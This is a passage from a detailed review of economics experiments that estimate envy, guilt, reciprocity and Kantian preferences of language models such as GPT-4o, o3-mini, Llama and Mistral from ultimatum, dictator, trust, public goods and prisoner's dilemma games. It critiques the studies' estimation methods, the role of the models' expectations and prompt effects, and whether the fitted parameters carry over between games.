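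Even with the scale fixed, there are few data on envy, because only offers above half help estimate α. OLMo 2 has the lowest published envy estimate because it had the highest ratio of offers above half to offers below half. The guilt estimate for Llama 4 Scout is also very imprecise. Its standard error of 0.88 on the log scale gives a 95 percent interval from about 0.5 to 14.

Cook and colleagues argue that the formula describes the models well because λ is small and the size of the pot made no difference. But the offers don't determine λ separately, and the published values imply considerable noise. For Mistral Small 3.1, with offers in steps of 10 percent, these values predict an even split a little under half of the time, a 40 percent offer about a quarter of the time and an offer above half about a tenth of the time. They also don't describe the model under every wording, since it offered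 only a few percent when the prompt asked for advice instead of making it a player. The nine λ values are close together even though the models behave quite differently, possibly because the fitting procedure stopped near its starting point.

### Offers above half

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) found ultimatum offers that are even harder to reconcile with the formula. They tested six models with pots of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a human, against either a human or another AI. They ran each combination about 50 times.

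On average, GPT-5 mini offered 7.5 percent of the pot, Mistral 7B offered 62 percent, and Llama 3.2 (3B) offered 68 percent. The larger Llama 3.3 (70B) offered more than 90 percent when it played for itself against another AI, but around 20 percent when it advised a human. Four of the six models tended to offer less as the pot grew, unlike in the dictator experiment of Cook and colleagues.

Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, no player wants to give more than half. Fear of rejection doesn't explain larger offers either if the proposer expects a responder of the same kind, because such a responder always accepts half. Offering more than half could still make sense if the proposer believes that some responders would reject an even split.

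In their explanations, the models often describe rejection as the main danger and a fair split as a way to get the offer accepted. In one run, Mistral advised a human to keep $1 and offer $9 to an AI, to maximize the chance of a payoff above zero. In the January 2026 version of their paper, Araujo and Uhlig suggested that training models to be helpful and polite had produced an "altruistic mode". In the revised abstract, they write that these offers "actually reflect acceptance risk".

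The explanations are weak evidence by themselves, and Araujo and Uhlig warn that a stated reason may not be what produced the offer. Fear of rejection also can't explain the $9 offer if the aim was to earn as much as possible, because keeping $1 earns more on average than keeping $5 only if the $9 offer is more than five times as likely to be accepted as an even split. The advice makes more sense if the aim was only to avoid ending with nothing.

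Llama 3.3 offers far more than the minimum it would accept as a responder. For a $10 pot with two AI players, Araujo and Uhlig estimated from regressions that it would accept as little as about 2 percent and offer about 92 percent. They calculated that, against an AI with the same minimum, the model gave up 96 percent of what it could have earned.

A dictator version of the same prompts would be a better test. If a model offers 90 percent to avoid rejection, the offer should drop when the other player can't refuse. The closest comparison is for Gemma 3 (27B), which gave nothing as a dictator in Cook and colleagues' experiment and offered about 23 percent on average as the proposer in Araujo and Uhlig's. One would expect that difference from a selfish player who takes rejection into account, but the two experiments used different prompts.

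The responder data are more useful for estimating envy. Araujo and Uhlig asked each model for the lowest share it would accept, and the threshold formula converts the averages into values of α. GPT-5 mini's average threshold was 0.2 percent, which gives an α of about 0.002. Mistral 7B's was 47 percent, which gives an α of about 7, though a small change in a threshold this close to an even split changes α a lot.

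An average threshold can also combine very different thresholds for different pot sizes. In Araujo and Uhlig's regressions for Llama 3.3 playing for itself against another AI, the lowest acceptable share rises from about 2 percent of a $10 pot to about 53 percent of a $10,000 pot. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, the threshold is the same share of every pot, so no single α can fit this increase, and no α can produce a threshold above half.

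### Whether models have more guilt than envy

The table compares the usable estimates with the human ones, though for some models the data give only a limit. A proposer whose guilt parameter β is above 0.5 would offer half, so GPT-5 mini's very low offers imply a β below 0.5. The GPT-4o values come from the $50 gift and the $1 minimum that Wang and colleagues recorded.

| Player | Guilt β | Envy α | Basis |
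| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, weighted average | 0.33 | 0.47 | 40 articles, Nunnari and Pozzi |
| People, estimated individually | 0.47 | 1.18 | Ultimatum and dictator choices, Blanco and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | At least 0.5 | 0.01 | Dictator gift and minimum acceptable offer |
| Seven models with guilt minimums of 0.70 to 0.90 | At least 0.70 to 0.90 | Not determined | Dictator offers, Cook and colleagues |
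| Llama 4 Maverick | At most 0.46 | Not determined | Dictator offers, Cook and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | Below 0.5 | 0.15 | Dictator offers of zero, 12% average threshold |
| GPT-5 mini | Below 0.5 | 0.002 | Low offers, 0.2% average threshold |
| Gemma-7B | Not determined | At most 0.125 | Accepts any positive offer, Corazzini and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | Not determined | 0.12 | 10% average threshold, Araujo and Uhlig |
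| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (32B) | Not determined | 0.25 | 16% average threshold, Araujo and Uhlig |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | Not determined | 1.3 | 36% average threshold, Araujo and Uhlig |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | Not determined | 7.1 | 47% average threshold, Araujo and Uhlig |

GPT-4o is the only model in the table whose guilt clearly exceeds its envy. GPT-5 mini has hardly any envy, and its offers are consistent with any guilt below 0.5. Llama 3.2 (3B) and Mistral 7B v0.2 appear to have high envy. Seven models that Cook and colleagues fitted have high guilt, but their envy is unknown, and the published values put guilt above envy for four of them.

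Corazzini and colleagues claim that language models show more guilt than envy, the reverse of the human ordering. Their formula for guilt makes that result almost inevitable. Any model that offers about half gets a guilt of about 0.5, and its envy (α) is below 0.5 as long as it accepts offers of 25 percent. The formula would also reverse the ordering for people, since human proposers who offer 45 percent would get a guilt of 0.55, higher than the 0.47 that Nunnari and Pozzi report for human envy.

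Human estimates also show α above β less consistently than the claim assumes. Of the 140 pairs of estimates in Nunnari and Pozzi, 83 had an α no larger than β.

Low envy has better support, since four of the six models that Araujo and Uhlig tested had average thresholds below 20 percent. Many models' dictator offers support high guilt, but they usually give only a lower limit. The list of choices that Blanco and colleagues gave to people could measure guilt more precisely, but none of these four studies of language models used it. Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025) estimated GPT-4o's parameters from games in which both players move, where reciprocity can also influence the choices.

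## Reciprocity, trust and moral rules estimated from games with two movers

GPT-4o's $50 gift in the dictator game shows how it values another player's money when that player has done nothing. Measuring reciprocity requires a game in which the model responds to another player's move. Games with two movers allow this, but the first mover's choice depends on what it expects to get back.

In a small trust game, two players start with 30 points each. The first player can leave the points as they are or invest. If the first player invests, the second can either share, which gives both players 60 points, or keep the proceeds, which gives the second player 90 and the first player 10. A selfish first player invests if it thinks the chance of sharing is above 40 percent. An altruistic first player may invest even if it is certain that the second player will keep the proceeds. It then loses 20 points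 while the other player gains 60, so investing is worthwhile if it values the other player's points at more than one third of its own. The choice to invest therefore doesn't show whether the first player expects the second to share or cares about the second player's points.

Putting the same player in the second role helps, because a selfish player then keeps the 90 points however optimistic it was as an investor. An altruist shares if its weight on the other player's points is above 0.6, because it gives up 30 points and the other player gains 50. But a player may also share because the other player invested. To test for this, a researcher can offer the same choice when nobody has invested: 60 points each, or 90 for the player and 10 for the other. A player who shares only after an investment is reciprocating. Charness and Rabin built their experiments on such comparisons.

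### Reward and retaliation in GPT-4

Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, adapted classic laboratory experiments on social preferences to test GPT-4, then the leading model. They gave it no worked examples and asked it to reason step by step before filling in an answer template. They explained its choices using an economic model, regressions and summaries of the reasons it gave.

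GPT-4's choices depended on how money was distributed and how others had behaved, as people's choices do. They gave more weight to fairness than people's choices do, and GPT-4 was less likely than people to reward a cooperative act. It retaliated strongly against acts it treated as uncooperative or harmful.

GPT-4's pattern resembles an exaggerated version of what Charness and Rabin found in people, who also reacted more to selfish behavior than to generous behavior. GPT-4's dislike of inequality may also explain part of the result. A player who dislikes inequality won't make a costly gift that widens the gap, such as Charness and Rabin's split of 375 and 750, whether or not the other player has been kind. The share of generous choices therefore reflects both inequality aversion and reciprocity, and only the change in that share after a kind act measures reciprocity.

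GPT-4 also responded to cues about whether the other player belonged to its own group. None of the utility functions described earlier has a term for group membership, so a profile fitted to games with strangers would not predict that response.

### Guilt, envy and a Kantian weight for GPT-4o

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) provides the most detailed estimates from games with two movers. Its main purpose is to fine-tune GPT-4o toward chosen preferences, but it begins by measuring the preferences of the unmodified August 2024 version. The games come from an experiment in which Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger (2024) estimated the preferences of 112 people.

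GPT-4o played a sequential prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and an ultimatum game, each with six sets of payoffs. In the ultimatum game, the proposer could offer 50 points each or one unequal split, which ranged from 60/40 to 85/15 across the payoff sets. A rejection left both players with 10 points. Lu and colleagues ran 50 sessions, each covering all 18 scenarios. According to *LLMs as Machini Moralis*, a January 2026 version of the paper, each scenario was a separate conversation at a temperature of 1, with a reply of at most 20 characters. Lu and colleagues discarded the 3.2 percent of replies that broke the format.

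In each scenario, the model stated what it would do in both roles, including how it would reply to each first move that called for a reply. It also guessed what percentage of the other participants would make the same choices. The table shows averages for people, GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025 that Lu and colleagues ran as a check.

| Choice | People did | People expected | GPT-4o did | GPT-4o expected | o3-mini did | o3-mini expected |
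| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperates first | 30% | 33% | 97% | 53% | 1% | 11% |
| Cooperates after cooperation | 31% | 28% | 98% | 67% | 1% | 6% |
| Cooperates after defection | 6% | 11% | 2% | 33% | 0% | 5% |
| Trust game, invests | 44% | 42% | 97% | 59% | 0% | 6% |
| Shares after an investment | 33% | 28% | 95% | 64% | 0% | 3% |
| Ultimatum game, offers an equal split | 51% | 50% | 96% | 61% | 2% | 10% |
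| Accepts the unequal split | 91% | 83% | 92% | 63% | 100% | 95% |

To summarize these choices, Lu and colleagues used a formula that combines envy and guilt with the *homo moralis* idea:

U = (1 − κ) · own payoff + κ · own payoff if the other player used the same strategy − α · other's lead − β · own lead

Each term is an average over the ways the game could go, given the model's predictions about other players. Lu and colleagues estimated α, β, the Kantian weight κ and the choice noise λ together by maximum likelihood, using pooled data from all three games.

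*AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, a later policy memo by three of the same researchers (Chen, Hansen and Lu), reports different numbers for the same experiment. The memo cites the 2025 paper as its source, but its numbers differ from those in the January and February 2026 versions of that paper, which match each other.

| Parameter | GPT-4o, 2026 paper | GPT-4o, memo | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
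| Guilt β | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Envy α | 0.035 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Kantian weight κ | 0.054 | Indistinguishable from zero | 0.10 |
| Choice noise λ | 1.77 | Not given | 7.19 |

In both sources, GPT-4o's estimated guilt is more than twice the human level. The memo's estimate of envy is close to the human level, but the paper's is far below it. The two envy estimates differ by 28 of the paper's standard errors, so sampling error cannot explain the gap. The Kantian weight is small in both sources, but in the paper it is almost four standard errors above zero.

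The ultimatum replies can settle most of the disagreement about envy. A responder gets a utility of 15 − 70α from accepting 15 points while the proposer gets 85, and 10 from rejecting. At the memo's α of 0.18, accepting is worth 2.4, so the model should usually reject. It should also slightly prefer to reject an offer of 20. GPT-4o accepted 15 points in 54 percent of runs and 20 points in 96 percent. The near-even split at 15 points implies an α of about 0.07. That is well below the memo's estimate but twice the paper's, which also has to fit the other two games.

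By the thresholds derived earlier, GPT-4o would give half as a dictator with a β of 0.61 or 0.67, which matches the $50 gifts that Wang and colleagues recorded from a later version. As a responder, it would accept anything above about 3 percent of the pot with an α of 0.035, or above about 13 percent with an α of 0.18. The 3 percent minimum is closer to the $1 minimum in Wang and colleagues' experiment. With the human values, a dictator would give nothing and a responder would reject offers below 12 percent.

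Two features of the human estimates make the comparison less direct. The human α of 0.16 is low compared with Nunnari and Pozzi's unweighted average of 0.63 for games, so what counts as "close to human" depends on the benchmark. The human λ of 7.19 also reflects differences between 112 people, which repeated samples of GPT-4o don't contain.

The formula has no term for reciprocity, so it treats any repayment of a kindness as guilt. These games also have no version in which the second mover faces the same choice without a first move. The dictator gifts suggest that GPT-4o splits money equally even when it has no kindness to repay, but Wang and colleagues tested a different version of the model with different prompts.

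### Whether GPT-4o ignores the payoffs

Lu and colleagues describe GPT-4o's cooperation as largely insensitive to payoffs, and Chen, Hansen and Lu call such assistants "nice but naïve". If that were right, the fitted guilt parameter would describe a habit of cooperating, and it would fail to predict choices in any game where the payoffs favored not cooperating.

The claim can be checked against the guilt formula, under which a second mover returns cooperation if β is larger than the points it gives up divided by the lead it avoids. In the first scenario below, it can take 90 points and leave the other player 10, or settle for 45 each. Cooperating gives up 45 points and avoids a lead of 80, so it requires a β above 0.56.

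| Game | Keeping everything | Cooperating | β needed | People who cooperate | GPT-4o cooperates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 90 and 10 | 45 each | 0.56 | 15% | 90% |
| Trust | 80 and 20 | 50 each | 0.50 | 27% | 86% |
| Trust | 90 and 10 | 50 each | 0.50 | 18% | 88% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 90 and 10 | 55 each | 0.44 | 20% | 100% |
| Trust | 90 and 10 | 60 each | 0.38 | 25% | 98% |
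| Trust | 80 and 20 | 60 each | 0.33 | 35% | 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 90 and 10 | 65 each | 0.31 | 31% | 98% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 80 and 20 | 65 each | 0.25 | 29% | 100% |
| Trust | 90 and 10 | 70 each | 0.25 | 40% | 98% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 90 and 10 | 75 each | 0.19 | 40% | 100% |
| Trust | 80 and 20 | 70 each | 0.17 | 51% | 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 80 and 20 | 75 each | 0.08 | 50% | 98% |

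A player with β = 0.61 should cooperate in all twelve scenarios, so the fitted preference predicts flat cooperation. But GPT-4o kept everything in 5 to 7 of the 50 runs in each of the three scenarios where cooperation requires the most guilt, and in at most one run in each of the other nine. A player with a guilt parameter a little above 0.56 and some noise in its choices would make its errors in those same three scenarios. GPT-4o's replies as an ultimatum responder also changed with the payoffs. It almost always accepted until the offer fell to 15 points.

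These twelve scenarios vary enough to distinguish between people, most of whom have a β well below 0.5, but they barely test a model with a high β. It would help to add a prisoner's dilemma in which the second mover can either take 90 points and leave the other player 10, or cooperate so that each gets 20. Cooperating there requires a β of about 0.88, so a model with β = 0.61 would take the 90 points, while a model that follows a rule of returning cooperation would still cooperate. Chen, Hansen and Lu suggest that cooperating regardless of the payoffs could be a sign that a system recognizes the standard games and plays them "fairly". Detecting this would require payoffs outside the range that van Leeuwen and Alger used.

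The same narrowness affects the Kantian weight, κ. A Kantian second mover considers what it would earn on average across both roles if everyone did the same. When mutual cooperation gives each player 45 points, it does better if everyone who receives cooperation keeps the proceeds, because it would then average 50 points, with 90 in one role and 10 in the other. That is the only one of the twelve scenarios in which the Kantian motive weighs against cooperating, and GPT-4o cooperated there in 90 percent of runs. The Kantian motive is neutral in the two trust scenarios with 50 points each, and in the rest it favors cooperating, as guilt does. Lu and colleagues suspect that the small κ reflects a fixed rule of cooperating when possible. They call all the parameters "pseudo-true values", meaning that they reproduce the behavior within the assumed formula but are not claimed to recover what drives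 it.

### What the first mover expects

GPT-4o invested in 97 percent of trust games, and its stated expectations make that easy to explain without any generosity.

In one scenario, both players get 30 points if the first player doesn't invest. If the first player invests, the second can either share, giving each player 50, or keep 90 and leave the first with 10. GPT-4o guessed that 60 percent of participants would share. At that rate, investing would earn the first player an average of 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10 = 34 points, so a selfish player who expected this would invest. Only 18 percent of van Leeuwen and Alger's subjects shared, which lowers the average to about 17 points.

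If a researcher assumes that the model knows how people behave, investing appears to sacrifice 12.8 points on average to give the other player 52.8, which implies that the model puts a weight of at least 0.24 on the other player's money. If the researcher instead uses the model's own guess about how people behave, the same choice is compatible with a weight of zero. A selfish player with GPT-4o's expectations would invest in all six trust scenarios, while one with accurate expectations about these people would invest in three.

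In the ultimatum game, the error arises because GPT-4o underestimated how often people accept unequal splits, predicting 63 percent when the actual rate was 91 percent. For the 75/25 split it predicted 66 percent, and at that rate a selfish proposer would expect 52.9 points from the unequal offer and 50 from the equal one. A β of 0.09 is then enough to make the equal offer more attractive. At the true acceptance rate of 90 percent, the unequal offer would earn 68.5 points on average, so a researcher who assumed accurate expectations would conclude from an equal offer that β is above 0.41.

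Wrong beliefs can also make a model look less generous than it is. The reasoning model o3-mini estimated that 2 percent of participants would share in the trust scenario above. An altruist with that belief would invest only if its weight on the other player's money exceeded 0.32. A researcher who used the true sharing rate of 18 percent would conclude from a refusal that the weight was below 0.24, when it could be as high as 0.32.

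Lu and colleagues avoid assuming accurate beliefs by putting the model's own guesses about the other player into the formula. This works only if those guesses are the expectations behind its choices. GPT-4o gave its choices before its guesses in the same short reply, so the written guesses could not have influenced the choices. The guesses also don't fit either plausible opponent. They were far too optimistic about cooperation if GPT-4o expected to play people, and they should have been close to 100 percent for most choices if it expected to play copies of itself. Lu and colleagues count the gap between GPT-4o's guesses and its actions as an inconsistency. In contrast, people's guesses were close both to their own choices and to what other people did.

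The guesses also affect the fitted noise. Because the model plans for both roles in advance, the formula weights each reply by the probability that the other player makes the move it replies to. GPT-4o guessed that 57 percent of proposers would offer an equal split when the alternative was 85/15, so its reply to the 15-point offer counts for 43 percent of its full value. If it really expected nearly everyone to offer an equal split, that reply would barely affect its utility, and the formula would predict nearly equal probabilities for the two replies at the fitted λ.

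Using only the second mover's choices gives a safer estimate because it doesn't require knowing the model's expectations. For GPT-4o, these choices give a β above roughly 0.56 and an α of about 0.07.

### Replies that depend on the prompt

Even the replies can depend on how the games are presented. Lu and colleagues adapted the instructions that people had received for language models, and also ran GPT-4o on the original instructions. In the prisoner's dilemma, after the first player defected, GPT-4o cooperated in 95 percent of runs with the original instructions and in 2 percent with the adapted ones. The other averages in that game barely changed.

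No set of envy and guilt values can explain the behavior under the original instructions. A player who cooperates with a defector ends with 10 or 20 points while the other player gets 80 or 90, although defecting would give both the same moderate amount. Doing this in all six scenarios requires an envy parameter α below −0.25, which means the player values the richer player's points. Yet the same model rejected 15 points in 46 percent of runs, which requires an α of about 0.07. Adding a reciprocity term doesn't help, because the model rewards one unkind move and punishes the other. Chen, Hansen and Lu describe the findings as robust to wording, which is true of the high cooperation rates but not of the evidence of reciprocity.

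The layout of the questions offers a simpler explanation. In the prisoner's dilemma, "1" is always the cooperative option, and the prompt always names it first. A model that tends to answer "1" would cooperate in all three positions, as GPT-4o did with the original instructions. The adapted prompt, as printed in the paper's appendix, also shows two sample answers. In the first, the player cooperates when moving first, cooperates after cooperation and defects after defection, and GPT-4o gave that pattern in nearly every run. The first sample answers for the trust and ultimatum games begin with "1" in both roles, which also matches what GPT-4o usually did.

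Copying can't fully explain GPT-4o's answers, since its guesses differed from the sample guesses and its choices changed a little with the payoffs. Swapping the options and the sample answers in half of the runs, as in the test Buchanan and Foster applied to portfolios, would show how much of the 98 percent cooperation is due to the layout.

The printed prompt for the trust game also contradicts itself. In the opening sentences, the second player chooses only if the first player goes right, but in the list of payoffs, the second player chooses only if the first player goes left. If GPT-4o received this text, its answer of "left" could mean investing or declining to invest, depending on which part it followed.

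### Reasoning models that keep the money

The two reasoning models that Lu and colleagues tested, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated, though GPT-4o nearly always did with the same prompts. As ultimatum responders, they accepted every unequal offer, which implies an α below 0.07. In the scenario where the second mover gives up only 5 points by cooperating and the other player gains at least 55, each model cooperated in at most 3 percent of runs. That puts β below about 0.08 and rules out the possibility that o3-mini was altruistic but its pessimism hid this in the trust game. Lu and colleagues compare this behavior to that of *homo economicus*, the self-interested agent of economic theory. It also contradicts the memo's statement that the other models in the paper show patterns similar to GPT-4o's.

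A low β for these models may not reflect a preference. The adapted instructions tell the player to choose what it thinks will maximize its points. A reasoning model that follows this instruction will defect, keep the investment and accept 15 points out of 100, whatever it would do without the instruction. GPT-4o cooperated despite receiving the same instruction. The difference between a β of 0.61 and one below 0.08 could therefore reflect how closely each model follows instructions, and the first step in testing this would be to run the games without that sentence.

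## Whether parameters from one game predict another

GPT-4o's $50 gifts in the dictator game imply a guilt parameter β of at least 0.5. With β that high, the Fehr-Schmidt formula predicts that GPT-4o, as the trustee in a trust game, will return money until both players have the same amount, and that in a sequential prisoner's dilemma it will pass after the other player has passed. If it does neither, β only describes how GPT-4o divides $100 with a passive partner. Researchers test this by fitting the parameters in one game and using them unchanged to predict behavior in another. Economists first did this with people, with mixed results.

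### How well people's parameters carry over

Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, had the same people play an ultimatum game, a dictator game, a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. They estimated each person's α and β from thresholds and then tested the formula's predictions across the games. For example, passing after a pass in the $100 prisoner's dilemma requires a β above one third, so someone with β = 0.6 should pass and someone with β = 0.2 should not.

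The formula predicted the group fairly well and individuals less well. Suppose 40 of 100 people have a β high enough to cooperate in some other game, and 40 people do cooperate. The group prediction is exactly right. But if β had no connection to who cooperates, only about 16 of the 40 cooperators would have a high β, and the formula would be right about 52 of the 100 people, hardly better than a coin flip. Blanco and colleagues concluded that the formula captures different motives in different games, and that these motives are only weakly correlated within a person.

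Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk (2019) got a more encouraging result in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* by sorting people into a few types. They found a strongly altruistic type, a moderately altruistic type and one that dislikes being behind. People stayed in their types over time, and a model with three types predicted new choices almost as well as separate estimates for every person.

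Types can also reflect beliefs, though. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues with more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona. Two players chose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each got 10 points if both cooperated and 5 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got S points and the other got T. Varying S from 0 to 10 and T from 5 to 15 gave 121 games. The experimenters found five types of player.

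| Type | Share of people | Cooperates if | A motive that would produce this |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimist | 20% | T is below 10 | Own points, expecting the other to cooperate |
| Pessimist | 21% | S is above 5 | Own points, preparing for the worst |
| Envious | 30% | S is at least T | Own points minus the other player's |
| Trustful | 17% | Always | The joint payoff |
| Undefined | 12% | At random | None |

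Optimists and pessimists, who together make up 41 percent of the sample, can have the same utility function, U = x, and differ only in what they expect the other player to do. A researcher who fitted social preferences to their choices without modeling their expectations would probably mistake this difference in expectations for a difference in preferences.

These results set a modest standard for language models. A model under a fixed prompt is more like a single subject than a population, so the weaker result for individuals is the better comparison.

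### One formula for several games

In *A Turing Test of Whether AI Chatbots Are Behaviorally Similar to Humans*, Qiaozhu Mei, Yutong Xie, Walter Yuan and Matthew Jackson (2024) made a well-known early attempt to describe a model's play in several games with one utility function. They had versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play games including the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games and a prisoner's dilemma. They estimated that the chatbots acted as if they maximized an average of their own payoff and their partner's.

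A player that values its own payoff and the other player's equally sends everything in a trust game, because the money triples on the way. It accepts every ultimatum offer, because rejecting destroys money. In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating always raises the total payoff, it cooperates whatever the other player does. These predictions agree with much of what Mei and colleagues observed. Cera Palatsi and colleagues reported that GPT-4 was more trusting and generous than people in the trust game and more cooperative than the median person in the prisoner's dilemma.

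However, the formula gives a dictator no reason to choose $50 over $0 or $100, and a trustee no reason to return one amount rather than another. It also does not explain why GPT-4 cooperated conditionally in the prisoner's dilemma, as people do, depending on what had happened earlier. When cooperation always raises the total, a player that only maximizes the average has no reason to do this. The average therefore describes GPT-4's generosity better than its reactions to other players.

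Cera Palatsi and colleagues later ran three small open models on the 121 games. They didn't fit a utility function, but they could see whether a model followed one rule as the payoffs changed. Mistral 7B mostly cooperated when T was at most 10 and cooperated less above that, much like the human optimists. Qwen2.5-7B stayed close to the Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best reply to the other's. Llama 3.1 (8B) came closest to people's average behavior, cooperating 40 percent of the time compared with 48 percent for people.

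The Llama result is weaker evidence of a profile than it may seem. People's average behavior in these games combines five types, most of which follow quite different rules, so a model that matches the average doesn't necessarily resemble any one person. The match also depended on the method. When the researchers asked Llama for its choice directly, its cooperation looked almost random. The human pattern appeared only after they prompted it to reason in steps, used another model to filter out responses that failed a logic check, and extracted the choices from the rest.

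### Four models in four games

Wang and colleagues compared their four models with the human data that Mei and colleagues used. The table lists the statistically significant differences in the four decisions that affected another player's money, with exact amounts where a model always gave the same answer.

| Model | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer | Smallest offer it accepts | Public goods contribution |
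| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | More than people ($50) | No difference | Less than people ($1) | No difference |
| DeepSeek-V3 | More than people | No difference | No difference | More than people ($10 of $20) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No difference | No difference | Less than people | No difference |
| Qwen2.5-7B | More than people | More than people | Less than people | Less than people |

A single α and β could produce GPT-4o's whole row of results. A β above 0.5 and an α of about 0.01 fit its gift and its $1 minimum acceptable offer. With that β, it should also offer half as a proposer, which is consistent with its offers not differing from those of people, who usually offer 40 to 50 percent.

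The public goods game had four players with $20 each, and every dollar contributed returned 50 cents to each of them. Contributing a dollar therefore costs the player 50 cents. As long as the player contributes less than each of the other three, the dollar also narrows its lead over all of them by $1, which is worth β. So a player with β above 0.5 contributes until it matches the lowest of the three. Beyond that point it would feel guilt toward only two people and envy toward one, and another dollar is worthwhile only if

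2β/3 − α/3 > 0.5

With α = 0.01, this requires a β above about 0.76. GPT-4o's values therefore predict that it will match either the lowest or the middle contribution it expects from the others.

Any contribution from $0 to $20 fits this prediction if the model has suitable expectations, so the game is a weak test of envy and guilt. It does help test another explanation of GPT-4o's $50 and $1, which is that the model values everyone's money equally but values each extra dollar to a person slightly less than the last. Suppose such a player expects the others to contribute $10 each. If it contributes all $20, it ends with $25 and each of them with $35. Its last dollar costs it 50 cents and gives each of the three others 50 cents. That is worthwhile unless a dollar is worth more than three times as much to someone with $25 as to someone with $35, so the player should contribute everything.

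GPT-4o evidently didn't always contribute $20. DeepSeek always contributed $10, which was significantly more than people gave. If GPT-4o had always contributed $20, it would have differed from people even more, but Wang and colleagues report no such difference. The combination of guilt and very little envy better describes GPT-4o's row.

DeepSeek's row also fits the formula if the model expects the others to contribute about $10, but DeepSeek may simply choose the midpoint. In a risk game with 100 boxes, one of which hides a bomb, the player earns a dollar for each box it opens and nothing if it finds the bomb. DeepSeek usually opened 50, which is both the midpoint and the choice that earns the most on average, because opening n boxes is worth n × (100 − n)/100 dollars. Neither answer shows whether DeepSeek calculated or chose the middle out of habit. A public goods game in which the others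 announce contributions of $3 would distinguish guilt from this habit, since guilt predicts a contribution of $3 and the habit predicts $10.

Qwen's row is harder to explain with altruism. A player with a fixed weight on other people's money gives in a one-for-one dictator game only if it values their dollars at least as much as its own. In the public goods game, it contributes if that weight is above one third, since it gives up 50 cents and three other people receive 50 cents each. So a player that gives in the dictator game would contribute everything in the public goods game. Qwen gave more than people did in the dictator game but contributed less than they did in the public goods game. Guilt can still explain both choices if Qwen expected at least one of the other players to contribute little.

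Llama's average is a poor summary of its behavior, whatever formula a researcher uses. Across the experiment's five decisions, its answers had a typical spread of 22 percent of the available range, compared with 3 percent for DeepSeek and 5 percent for GPT-4o. People's spread was 23 percent, but that reflects differences between people.

One pair of values can therefore produce most of these rows, mainly because the researcher can choose what each model expected of the others. A demanding test must not allow that choice.

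### Three dilemmas with an announced partner

Abels and colleagues tested three open-weight models: Gemma 4 (31B) from Google, Muse Glimmer (30B) from Meta and Qwen 3.8 (27B) from Alibaba. In each of three games, the model played one to five rounds with a scripted partner. They told the model the rule its partner followed, so it did not have to guess how the partner would act. Both players received 10 tokens per round and chose a number from 0 to 10.

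- In the public goods game, each token contributed returns part of its value to the contributor and part to the partner.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose some of the tokens they kept if their joint contribution falls short of a threshold.
- In the common-pool resource dilemma, the players put effort into extracting from a shared stock, and each unit of effort earns less the more effort they put in together.

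Choices could also help or harm an environmental outcome, shown in units separate from the tokens. The fitted formula has weights for altruism (the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner), inequality and the environment.

The next table shows one round of each game for a player with an altruism weight of zero and for one with a weight of 0.5. Both ignore inequality and the environment. The amounts are the tokens that the player and the partner have at the end of the round. Where there is a risk of loss, the amounts are averages.

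| One round | Weight of zero | Weight of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods: a token returns 0.7 to the player and 0.9 to the partner, and the partner contributes 5 | Contributes 0 (14.5 and 8.5) | Contributes 10 (11.5 and 17.5) |
| Collective risk: the threshold is 5, the partner contributes 2, and a shortfall brings a 50% chance of losing half of what each kept | Contributes 0 (7.5 and 6) | Contributes 3 (7 and 8) |
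| Common pool: the partner's effort is 6, and each unit of effort gains 0.1 tokens for every unit by which the total is below 18 | Effort of 6 (13.6 each) | Effort of 3 (12.7 and 15.4) |

The public goods game separates the two players most clearly. In the third game, the selfish player stops at 6 because more effort would reduce its own return. Stopping there also leaves the partner with a good income, so a high partner payoff in that game is not evidence of altruism. Similarly, if the expected loss in the collective-risk dilemma is large enough, a selfish player covers the shortfall to protect its own tokens, which also protects the partner's.

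### What the same models choose when nobody responds

The models also completed fifteen elicitation tasks, which are one-shot choices among listed payoffs. Of the 220 questions in these tasks, 165 are about dividing money between the model and a passive recipient. These include 39 two-option choices from Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, the social value orientation test, and budgets with different prices of giving. The other 55 are about environmental causes, such as whether to keep tokens or spend them on retiring emission permits. Abels and colleagues fitted the same utility formula to these answers as to the game choices, so the weights are on the same scale.

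Without instructions about what to value, all three models weighted the recipient's payoff about as much as their own in the elicitation tasks, but their estimated altruism weight was close to zero in every game. Their inequality weights were near zero in both the tasks and the games. They put a large weight on the environment in the elicitation tasks and much less in the games, with almost none in the common-pool dilemma and somewhat more in the collective-risk dilemma.

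Different weights can sometimes lead to the same choices, so Abels and colleagues also used the model fitted to the elicitation tasks, without adjustment, to predict choices in the final round of each game. Every language model earned more for itself than predicted in every game. The difference was largest for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept a lot and left their partner with little, although their elicitation answers had implied a more balanced division. Gemma showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

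Poor planning can't explain why the models kept more than their elicitation answers implied, because nothing comes after the final round.

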